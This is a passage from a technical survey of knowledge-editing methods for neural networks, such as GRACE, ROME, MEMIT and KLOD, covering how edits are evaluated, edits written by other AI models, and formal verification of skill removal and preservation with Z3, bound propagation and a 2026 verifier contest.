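GRACE (Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) leaves the model's weights unchanged and attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry holds a key, a radius and a value. When an incoming vector lies within the radius of a stored key, the entry's value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer runs as usual.

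For the running example, let the entry have the key (1, 1), a radius of 0.5 and the value 3. The old output is 0 everywhere:

| Key | ROME | MEMIT, λ = 1 | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| (1.2, 1.1) | 3.4 | 2.04 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With GRACE, the edited layer equals a designed function over a whole region, returning a constant inside the ball and the old layer's output outside it. This is possible because the function doesn't have to be continuous, and the output jumps from 3 to 0 at the ball's edge. The preservation guarantee also holds for the whole model, so a text whose vectors never enter a ball gets exactly the old output.

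The radius is hard to choose. A small ball misses rewordings of the edited fact, while a large one captures unrelated text and applies the stored value to it. GRACE widens a ball when a nearby new edit has the same answer and shrinks it when the answers differ, but it adjusts the balls only to the edits received so far. REASSURE's feature-level patches for large image classifiers had a similar weakness.

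### Three scores and several ways to count

Since none of these guarantees covers the final text, researchers rely on test scores. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes the three usual scores. Reliability is accuracy on the edited prompts, generality is accuracy on rewordings of them, and locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model keeps its earlier answer.

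What counts as a correct answer varies between datasets, so Pohl and colleagues scored the same edits in several ways. They wrote 16 facts at a time into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used 2,048 examples from each dataset. Besides MEMIT they tested LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and two editors that only insert facts into the prompt. The table gives accuracy on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, over all types of question:

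| Editor | Each token of the answer ranks first | New answer likelier than the old one | Answer appears in 20 generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 31.2% | 86.6% | 46.2% |
| LoRA | 35.6% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| Facts in the prompt | 39.1% | 79.4% | 51.1% |
| Retrieved facts in the prompt | 36.5% | 80.0% | 50.5% |
| No edit | 9.5% | 61.4% | 20.0% |

MEMIT ranks first when the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one, but last when every token of the new answer has to be the model's top choice. The likelihood comparison ignores all other answers, so an edit can pass it even if the model gives some other answer a higher probability. Putting the facts in the prompt, without changing any weights, beat MEMIT on the other two measures.

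Searching the generated text for the expected answer can produce false matches. In one test, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian parliament and then named Rome as his birthplace, which the scoring program counted as a success. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that longer outputs produced more of these false matches.

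### Thousands of edits

Long series of edits expose differences that a batch of 16 can hide. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, wrote 3,000 facts into each of two models. These are the percentages for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, where "general ability" is the average over five benchmarks, including arithmetic, general knowledge and translation:

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | General ability |
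|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

Each ROME edit satisfies its equation when ROME writes it, but after 3,000 edits the model had lost most of the facts and most of its other abilities. AlphaEdit did much better but kept only 15.8% of the unrelated answers. Small disturbances below the cutoff can add up, unrelated prompts can produce keys outside the sample, and edits in one layer shift the keys in the next. These may all contribute to the loss, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. On the other model, Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit's reliability and generality fell to zero on CounterFact, though they reached 42.8% and 43.7% on a set of ordinary questions and answers.

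LocFT-BF and KLOD fine-tune a single matrix, and neither guarantees an exact edit. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the new answer's probability and can lower the others in any proportion. KLOD stops once that probability reaches 85%, and it penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens. On Llama, this reduced generality somewhat but preserved far more of the unrelated answers (locality). On Qwen, it improved both compared with LocFT-BF, though locality was still only 29.5%.

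The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because KLOD goes over the full set of facts several times while ROME writes each fact once. The reliability and generality scores are also lenient for every method, because the scoring program supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer before it checks the next one. A model that gets the first token wrong can still earn credit for the second.

### Must locality suffer?

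*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, presents a theorem to the effect that a successful edit has to damage unrelated facts, as the table might suggest. The theorem considers a matrix that stores n facts under keys with d coordinates, where the ratio α = n/d is above 1. The keys then can't all be orthogonal, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

The theorem assumes that the keys are nearly orthogonal. For keys of length 1, the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ between any two is at most c/√d in size, and the squared overlaps of one key with all the others add up to at most c²α. For Llama 2 7B, Guo takes c to be about 1.10. The claim is that any edit that changes the value stored under one key by exactly e must change the value under a random other key by an average of at least

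(c/√d) · |e| · (1 − 1/α)

Guo calls the condition on the edited key "perfect generalisation", but it covers only that one stored vector, not the other keys that rewordings produce.

Guo proves this by counting equations. Once a row of the matrix satisfies the condition for the edited key, it has d − 1 free numbers left. Leaving the other keys alone imposes n − 1 conditions on those numbers. Since n − 1 is larger than d − 1, Guo concludes that no solution exists and that the edit must disturb at least one other key.

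This conclusion doesn't follow, because some of the conditions may be redundant. The assumption limits overlaps only from above, so they can be zero. For example, with d = 3, the four keys can be (1, 0, 0) and three unit vectors spaced 120° apart in the plane of the other two coordinates. The overlaps are then 0 or −1/2, within the limit of 1.10/√3 ≈ 0.64, and the squared overlaps of any key add up to at most 0.5, within the limit of 1.61. An edit that acts only on the first coordinate can change the value under (1, 0, 0) by any amount and leave the other three values unchanged. According to the theorem, those three values should change by at least 0.16|e| on average, so the theorem is false as stated.

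A weaker result does hold. If the edited key is a weighted sum of the other keys, its value is the same weighted sum of their values, so it cannot change alone. Random keys almost always have this property when n is larger than d, and partway through the proof Guo in fact switches from the stated assumption to random keys. In that case ROME's formula gives the smallest possible disturbance. The average squared change can't be lower than e²/(k*·C⁻¹k*), and when random keys of length 1 far outnumber the dimensions, this is about

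e²/d

Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical disturbance is at least |e|/64, or 1.6% of the intended change. For random keys, an exact edit therefore conflicts with perfect locality, but the disturbance from a single edit can be small.

Guo also derives a limit on the number of edits,

K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α))

where η is the average size of an edit and τ the disturbance that the editor will tolerate. For Llama 2 7B this gives about 13 edits, after which Guo recommends retraining. The formula adds up the disturbances as if they all pointed in the same direction. But the proof treats the edits as independent, so their disturbances partly cancel and the total grows only with the square root of their number. With the variance that Guo writes down, the limit would be about 85 edits. The tolerance isn't independent evidence either, since Guo set it at the level where accuracy on trivia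 questions began to fall. Moving it between 0.05 and 0.15 moves the limit between 6 and 19.

The thesis also tests edited models on 5,000 trivia facts that the edits should have left alone:

| Number of edits | Facts retained after ROME | Facts retained after MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 72.9% |

Guo writes that retention falls below 90% at about 15 edits for ROME and about 25 for MEMIT, but in the table it does so near 11 and 16. The table's figure for ROME is close to the 13 edits Guo predicts, while its figure for MEMIT, which edits three layers, is less than half the predicted 38. The results are therefore weak evidence for Guo's formula, though they are good evidence that repeated edits with ROME and MEMIT do damage. Thirteen edits also can't be a limit for editing in general, because KLOD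 kept Llama 3's general ability almost intact after 3,000 edits to one matrix.

### Edits made by other AI models

All the editors above compute the new weights with a fixed algorithm. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published a blog post on what they call weight-space programming, in which a large language model reads another network's weights and chooses what to change. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a Python environment and the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million parameters. Astra could run the small model on practice problems in up to 50 rounds, but it used no gradient descent.

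The small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. The Chinese news site IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* reports that 85 of its first 96 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the loops to one direction in the model's internal vectors, which the feed-forward blocks of layers 15 and 19 were writing. It subtracted that direction from 64 columns of weights in each block, changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total:

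| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Part of such an edit can be exact. If the subtraction removes a column's entire component along the direction, that column adds nothing along it for any input. But other columns can still add to it, and no equation links the direction to whether an answer loops. Only tests could show how the edit affected looping, and in them a third of the answers still hit the limit.

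A replication reached similar scores with different edits. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the same small model to Claude Opus 5.5 and set the grading rules in advance. Claude raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1% with 50 rounds of practice problems, and to 51.4% with ten. Its edits changed the output stage rather than removing an internal direction. They rescaled the final normalisation, which makes the choice of words more random, and adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The rescaling alone raised the score to 20.9–22.1%, about a third of the gain, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement in following instructions. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, would probably have the same effect as the rescaling without editing any weights.

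Two unrelated edits had similar scores, which illustrates how little can be inferred from a benchmark about the function an edited model computes. Kundu's test used 500 problems with four attempts each, and the 95% interval for the gain with 50 rounds is 47.9 to 55.0 points. This interval estimates the gain in average accuracy on such problems and doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any one of them, or to a reworded version.

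Both studies used Gemma 3 270M as a control. It is also small and poor at mathematics, but it rarely loops. Astra's best edit raised its score from 6.8% to 7.7%, and Claude's edits made no clear difference. The edits to Qwen therefore seem to have worked by reducing the looping that kept the model from using abilities it already had.

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) objects that the MIT work judges an edit only by its effect on the target behaviour. The instruction test is a partial exception, but a model that stops looping will improve on almost any test, so it is weak evidence about unrelated behaviour. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, looked for side effects. They asked four large models to write a task into a smaller model's weights, so that it would no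 longer need examples in the prompt. The edits matched fine-tuning on the same examples and usually did not change how well the model predicted ordinary text, but performance fell when the wording changed. The sparsest edits used units that were almost inactive except on prompts in the expected format, so they depend on the key, as ROME's edits do.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) reports less favourable results. On its 42 tasks, which use networks from 2,000 to 7 billion parameters, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1. The paper concludes that current models can write working control policies but can't yet patch language models. The Qwen results suggest that whether they can depends on the fault and on how much feedback the editing model gets. *WeightBench* also found that the models couldn't tell an impossible edit from a hard one, whereas PRDNN's linear program can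 do this for a single layer.

Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra's skill probably comes from training on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. According to the article, the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra.

Very small networks can sometimes be verified as well as tested. Astra also repaired a network that drives a simulated car, which had been getting stuck on a ramp. It changed about 6,000 of the network's 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. If those runs are independent samples, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the car could still fail from a rare starting position. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), which used the approach to steer a real tractor, mentions a follow-up study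 by Gross that verified policies of this kind by model checking, which exhaustively examines the states a system can reach. Gross's policies choose among a finite set of actions, so they are far easier to check this way than a language model would be.

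## Checking an edited network

PRDNN and the other linear-programming editors prove their result while computing it. Fine-tuning, ROME and edits written by another AI model come without a proof, so someone has to check the finished network. Uddin and colleagues study how to check edits meant to remove one skill and keep another. Their method either proves that the edit succeeds at every input in a region or finds an input where it fails, though on larger networks it can end without an answer.

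### Removal and preservation

The smallest networks of Uddin and colleagues have two inputs and one output per skill, and a skill fires when its output is positive. A cut-down version needs only two hidden units. With inputs x and y between 0 and 1, let

A = 2 ReLU(x) − 1 and B = 2 ReLU(y) − 1

Skill A fires when x is above 0.5, and skill B when y is. Suppose an editor wants to remove skill A and switches off its hidden unit, so that A becomes −1 everywhere. Success then consists of two kinds of claim:

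- Removal: A ≤ 0 for every input with x between 0.6 and 1, where skill A used to fire.
- Preservation: B > 0 for every input with y at or above 0.6, and B ≤ 0 for every input with y at or below 0.4.

Each claim is an ordinary specification, so any verifier for this kind of network can check it. Preservation here requires only that the sign of B stay the same. An edit that lowered B from 0.9 to 0.01 would pass, so this guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee that the output is unchanged.

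A claim that holds on a region also holds on every part of it, and a claim proved on each of several regions holds on their union. An engineer can therefore check a large region piece by piece, and can check removal and preservation separately.

### Finding the certified radius

A claim's certified radius is how far its region can grow before the claim fails. The region cannot grow past the edge of the input domain. For example, the claim that B is positive when y is at least 0.6 has a radius of 0.1, because B is positive only when y exceeds 0.5.

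A program that can only ask a verifier yes-or-no questions finds this number by bisection. It first checks a radius of 0, then one so large that the region fills the domain. If the claim holds at the first and fails at the second, the program keeps testing the midpoint between the largest success and the smallest failure:

| Radius tried | Lowest y in the region | Lowest B | Claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|
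| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | no |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.1 | no |
| 0.075 | 0.525 | 0.05 | yes |
| 0.1125 | 0.4875 | −0.025 | no |
| 0.09375 | 0.50625 | 0.0125 | yes |
| 0.103125 | 0.496875 | −0.00625 | no |

After eight checks, the program knows that the radius lies between 0.09375 and 0.103125. Halving works because no success can lie beyond a failure. Narrowing a starting range of width E to a tolerance τ takes at most

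2 + ⌈log₂(E/τ)⌉

checks, so each extra decimal digit costs three or four. If the verifier runs out of time on a check, the program counts it as a failure. The lower number is then still a valid guarantee, but the true radius may lie above the upper one.

The claim fails at a radius of exactly 0.1 because B is 0 at y = 0.5. Removal claims still hold at their own certified radius because they allow an output of zero.

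Uddin and colleagues switched off skill A in a trained network with 16 hidden units. The removal held on the whole domain, and the preservation radius was 0.0996 both before and after the edit. This radius is the distance from the chosen region to the network's decision boundary. Starting the region at 0.7 instead of 0.6 would have given a larger radius for the same network.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) works in the opposite direction. The tool starts with a box around all the known inputs that follow a rule and uses a solver to search it for counterexamples. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the region, as a last resort to a single input where the rule is already known to hold.

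### Proof by a failed search

The exact check uses Z3, a program that solves systems of logical and arithmetic constraints. The editor gives Z3 the negation of the claim, and Z3 searches the region for an input that satisfies it. Any such input is a counterexample. If Z3 shows that none exists, the claim holds throughout the region.

Suppose the editor had lowered the bias of A's hidden unit by 0.4 instead of switching the unit off, so that A = 2 ReLU(x − 0.4) − 1. Z3 searches for an x between 0.6 and 1 with A > 0, treating the unit being on or off as separate cases. With the unit on, the condition becomes 2x − 1.8 > 0. x = 0.95 satisfies this, so the edit has failed. If the editor lowers the bias by 0.5 instead, the same case requires x > 1, which is outside the region. With the unit off, the condition is −1 > 0, which is impossible. Neither case has a solution, which proves removal throughout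 the region.

Every finite floating-point number is a fraction, so Uddin and colleagues give Z3 the exact weights, and the proof involves no rounding. The method is sound, and it is complete given enough time. But each ReLU doubles the number of possible cases, and although Z3 can rule out many of them together, the running time still grows quickly.

Models that read text add more choices, because each position can hold any token. When Uddin and colleagues encoded these choices as yes-or-no variables, Z3 exceeded its time limit at every model size they tried. They then let each position hold any weighted average of the token vectors, which requires only linear constraints. The real tokens are among these averages, so a proof covers every possible sequence. But Z3 may find a counterexample made of averages that no text produces, which leaves the claim undecided.

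With this relaxation they certified an edit to a small transformer that uses threshold gates instead of softmax. The circuit for skill A has an attention head and three feed-forward units. Skill A still works if only the attention head or only the feed-forward units are switched off. With the whole circuit off, the removal claim holds for every token sequence, even if each number in the embeddings shifts by up to 0.0156. The edit preserved skill B but reduced the shift it tolerates from 0.0344 to 0.0125.

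To see how far the exact route reaches, they timed one claim about unedited transformers of several sizes, with a limit of 300 seconds:

| Transformer | Token sequences only | With shifts of up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 wide, 1 head, length 4 | 32 s | 155 s |
| 8 wide, 1 head, length 6 | 40 s | 230 s |
| 8 wide, 1 head, length 8 | undecided | undecided |
| 12 wide, 1 head, length 6 | 31 s | timeout |
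| 16 wide, 1 head, length 6 | 120 s | timeout |
| 16 wide, 2 heads, length 8 | timeout | timeout |

Increasing the width (the count of numbers per token) from 8 to 12 is enough to prevent the check from settling the claim with shifts. More time did not help with the largest transformer, for which the check ran for over half an hour without a result at shifts of 0.01 and 0.05.

### Bounds for softmax and LayerNorm

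Z3's linear arithmetic can't express ordinary transformers, because softmax contains exponentials and LayerNorm divides by a square root. For these models, Uddin and colleagues use bound propagation, which extends the symbolic bounds described earlier from ReLU to curved functions.

For eˣ with x between 0 and 1, the straight line through the curve's endpoints lies above the curve, and the tangent at x = 0.5 lies below it. These two lines are up to 0.25 apart, but the corresponding lines for x between 0 and 0.1 are at most about 0.0013 apart. The gap shrinks roughly with the square of the interval's width, so these bounds are much tighter on small regions. In a deep network, the gaps from many functions add up, and later layers can magnify them.

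Bound propagation is sound but incomplete. On a small ReLU network, where both methods work, it gave the same radii as Z3 for every claim. This is good evidence that the program is correct, but the bounds could still be much looser on softmax.

The largest edited model is a transformer with two layers, four heads and 64 numbers per token. The noise can change 448 numbers, about nine times as many as in the exact proofs. A search found no separate group of heads and units responsible for skill A, so Uddin and colleagues removed the skill by cutting attention at particular positions. Accuracy then fell to chance on skill A and was 100% on skill B.

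Since the bounds may be loose, a certified radius found this way is a lower limit on the true one. An attack can provide an upper limit. It starts from a noisy input and repeatedly changes the noise in the direction that moves the output fastest towards a violation, pulling the noise back whenever it exceeds the permitted radius. If the attack succeeds, it has found a real counterexample, so the true radius can't be larger than the permitted one.

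| Claim | Certified radius | First successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A is gone | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
| Skill B is preserved, first claim | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| Skill B is preserved, second claim | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

The true removal radius is therefore between 0.0091 and 0.03. For the last claim, the attack succeeded only at ten times the certified radius, so either the bounds are very loose or the attack missed smaller violations. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius, where a success would have revealed a bug.

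### What tests can miss

Uddin and colleagues use the three-ReLU tent described earlier to prove that no finite, deterministic set of test inputs can establish removal over a region. Many practitioners would run the edited network on a large set of inputs instead of proving removal.

Take any finite set of test inputs. Their first coordinates are finitely many numbers, so somewhere in the removal region there is an interval from c − w to c + w that contains none of them. Now build a network in which skill A's output has a main part, which makes the skill work, and a tent of height βw over that interval. Lower the output's bias by half the tent's height, and give the main part enough margin to absorb this. The edit switches off the main part, which leaves

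A(x) = tent(x) − βw/2

At every test input the tent is zero, so the output is −βw/2 and the skill seems to be gone. But within w/2 of c, the tent is above half its height and the skill survives. Skill B runs on separate units, so even a solver would confirm that the edit preserves it. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, so the skill can survive on an arbitrarily small share of the region.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. Suppose a deterministic procedure makes finitely many queries and approves a network from which an edit has removed the skill. We can add a tall tent to the network's function that is zero at every queried input. Each query then gets the same answer as before, so the procedure makes the same queries and approves a network that still has the skill.

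The points in the earlier grid of 40,401 inputs were 0.002 apart, so the surviving band, which was 0.0006 wide, fitted between them. Z3 found an input inside the band.

The theorem does not cover randomised tests, which can help here. The band takes up 0.15% of the region, so the 300 random inputs that Uddin and colleagues also tried had a 64% chance of missing it, while 2,000 would have had a 95% chance of finding it. If m random tests produce no failures, then failures occupy less than about 3/m of the region, with 95% confidence. More tests lower this bound but cannot bring it to zero.

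The theorem also assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who can read the weights may be able to bound how steeply the output changes, in which case a finite grid can be enough, as in the certificates of Lv and colleagues. In the example, the tent is 0.6 high. With the bias used in the proof, the output at every grid point is −0.3, and no input is more than 0.001 from a grid point along the axis that matters. A slope bound of 300 would therefore prove removal, but the tent has a slope of 1,000, so the grid can miss it.

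Uddin and colleagues found three surviving skills among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, which suggests that such failures can arise without anyone building them. Each edit had passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random inputs, as well as the checks on skill B, before Z3 refuted it. Two million more random inputs missed the surviving regions, so these regions probably occupy less than 1.5 millionths of the domain. Ordinary use would almost never reach them, but an attacker who searches with gradients or a solver might.

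### When the output must ignore an input

An edited network can give a negative output for a skill and still use the information behind it. Uddin and colleagues therefore also check non-interference, a stricter property that requires skill A's output not to depend on a forbidden input at all. They give Z3 two copies of the edited network and search for two sets of inputs that differ only in the forbidden input but produce outputs more than κ apart. Bisection on κ then gives the largest influence the forbidden input can have.

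In one small network, the edit reduced the influence of the forbidden part of the input on the output from 22 to less than 0.001. In a second, deliberately entangled network, the edit provably removed skill A, but the influence fell only from 63 to 10. In the transformer with threshold gates, the influence fell to exactly 0. This proves equality over a region, since any two inputs that differ only in the forbidden part give the same output.

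Wurm proves that checking non-interference in a ReLU network is as hard as checking whether two networks are equal, which is co-NP-complete. An existing equality checker can check non-interference without modification.

### Deleting units or steering them

Switching off A's hidden unit in the two-skill example doesn't change B, because B gives that unit a weight of zero. The same holds in any network with one hidden layer if the deleted units have no connection to B. This guarantee is exact over the whole input domain, and an editor can confirm it from the weights without a solver. It also holds under rounding, because adding zero doesn't change a floating-point sum.

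Steering instead adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a dose, to the sums entering the hidden units. A common choice is the difference between the average activations on two groups of inputs, such as those with and without the skill. This vector usually affects units that serve other skills too. Suppose that a dose s lowers the sum into A's unit by s and the sum into B's unit by 0.3s:

| Edit | Highest A on the removal region | B at y = 0.6 | Preservation radius of B |
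|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Switch off A's unit | −1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Steer with dose 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Steer with dose 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | claim fails |

Removing A requires a dose of at least 0.5, but B fails at a dose of one third, so no dose removes A without making B fail. Uddin and colleagues found the same conflict when they steered a transformer.

They also prove how B's output responds in a network with one hidden layer. At a given input it shifts in proportion to the dose until some unit switches on or off. The shift per unit of dose is

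κ(x) = Σ (weight of unit j into B) × (entry j of the steering vector)

where the sum runs over the units active at x. In the example, κ is 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, and B starts at 0.2 when y = 0.6, which gives the limit of one third.

The effect was gradual in the trained networks. Skill B's radius fell from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at a steering dose of 4 and to 0.0656 at a dose of 16. At higher doses, preservation failed altogether.

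An editor can also steer only A's own units. A large enough dose then keeps them off for every input, which is the same as deleting them. Below that point, a larger dose can bring a removed skill back. Uddin and colleagues give an example with three units whose sums are always 1, 2 and 3. Their weights into A are 4, −4 and 2, and the bias is −1:

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

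A dose of 1 turns off only the first unit, and the second still keeps the output low. A dose of 2 turns off both, and the skill returns. A certificate for one dose therefore doesn't guarantee anything about a higher dose unless all the weights into A are positive or zero.

These theorems don't extend to deeper networks, where the effect of an edit passes through more nonlinear layers. When Uddin and colleagues deleted four units in the first layer of a deeper network, skill B's radius fell from 0.0938 to 0.0742. The deletion still preserved skill B, but changed its exact output.

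### Embedding noise and changed words

The transformer certificates cover small shifts in the numbers that represent a text. In the model with softmax, the smallest shift that turns one token into another is 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius of 0.0091. No other prompt lies within that radius, so the certificate can't cover a reworded question. The exact proofs, by contrast, cover every token sequence that their small models can accept.

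One way to cover rewordings is to choose a region that contains them. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 verification contest that does this for small sentence classifiers. Its designers generated variants of each sentence by changing letters, words or phrasing, turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around all the lists. The classifier has to give the same answer throughout the box.

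The contest's winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved the claim for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, because a box around the variants also contains all the points between them. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

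### Measuring drift on recorded prompts

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applies certificates to much larger models by guaranteeing less. Each certificate records how far an edit moves a model's internal vectors on a fixed list of prompts. It also includes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, so that anyone can rerun the prompts and confirm the figures.

In one test, Andric tried to make TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, refuse harmful requests. The edit scaled the output of the feed-forward block in layer 15 to about a third of its original size. The original model refused none of 12 harmful prompts and the edited model refused three, according to a keyword search. The edited model still answered all 12 harmless prompts. The edit changed the layer's output by at most 4.26 and the model's final internal vector by at most 42.23.

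Uddin and colleagues object that such a bound doesn't show how the edit affected a skill. The final vector moved a long way here, yet nine of the 12 harmful prompts still got no proper refusal. A small movement could also ruin a skill the editor wanted to keep. The bound also covers only the recorded prompts, so it can miss a tent.

Andric proves a theorem, which the proof checker Lean has confirmed, for extending the bound to all inputs. If layer i introduces an error of at most εᵢ, and layer j magnifies differences at most Lⱼ times, the final error is at most

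Σ εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ over all later layers j)

The theorem requires limits that hold for every input, but the certificates measure εᵢ only on recorded prompts. The magnification limits are also extremely loose, ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five layers that Andric lists. If each of the six layers after layer 15 had a limit of 160,000, the theorem would give a bound of about 7 × 10³¹ for an error of 4.26, whereas the measured value was 42.

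### Rounding, and skills without a definition

Because computers round numbers, Uddin and colleagues re-proved the claims about their small ReLU network with a margin of 10⁻⁹ and those about the threshold transformer with a margin of 10⁻⁶. Both margins are far larger than the rounding error. They also constructed a claim without a margin that Z3 proves but the program violates by about 10⁻¹⁶ on roughly a quarter of the region.

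The differences can be far larger in a language model. Andric copied TinyLlama's weights into a second program and compared the two. The output of a single layer differed by up to 0.04, which Andric attributes to numerical differences alone. With several layers replaced, the largest difference was 2.13. A certificate for such a model would need a margin large enough to cover these differences, or would have to apply to only one program.

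Proving claims about the rounded program directly is possible in principle, but Wurm cites a result of Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that doing so is PSPACE-complete for specifications written in bits. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, so the direct approach is unlikely to be easier.

A removal claim also needs a definition of the skill that a computer can apply to every input. The skills in these experiments, such as detecting whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks or adding two numbers modulo 5, have such definitions. "Helps with a cyberattack" does not, and people disagree about individual cases. An engineer could train a classifier to stand in for the definition, but the certificate would then be about the classifier's output, including its mistakes.

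### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An edited network of the usual kind needs no special verifier, so the annual contest is a good guide to what an editor can expect to prove. Thirteen tools competed in 2026. α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with case splits, which it adds wherever the bounds are too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems settled by α,β-CROWN |
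|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but it uses ReLU, and some of its problems let only a single pixel vary. The transformer benchmark already replaces LayerNorm with a simpler operation and lets each pixel shift by only one step on the 255-step brightness scale.

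Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. One benchmark rewrites networks so that more of their units can switch inside the region, without changing any output. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in it, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 94. An edit might also make a network harder to verify by letting more units switch.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result is hard to interpret because the designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, so a false proof could go unnoticed. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

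Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a reported proof is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. One benchmark in a contest for these tools tests their reliability with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN got 59 of the 60 problems right and one wrong, while NeuralSAT incurred eight penalties. Vibecheck, the contest's runner-up, incurred no penalties on any benchmark, although its developers had built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

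Rounding causes trouble in the contest too. The organisers now require a counterexample to lie exactly inside the input region, and they run it through one fixed program. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.

Language models were not among the contest's networks, but some researchers have started to verify them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA, another contest tool, even though it will leave some true claims unproved. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that GPT-2's most likely next word stays the same when the input shifts slightly. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, too many to bound one by one, so the method bounds the 20 leading candidates individually and uses a cruder limit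 for the rest. At one of the tested shifts, half of the 50 samples passed the check on the leading candidates and failed only the cruder one, so a better limit would help. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and the largest language models are more than 8,000 times its size.
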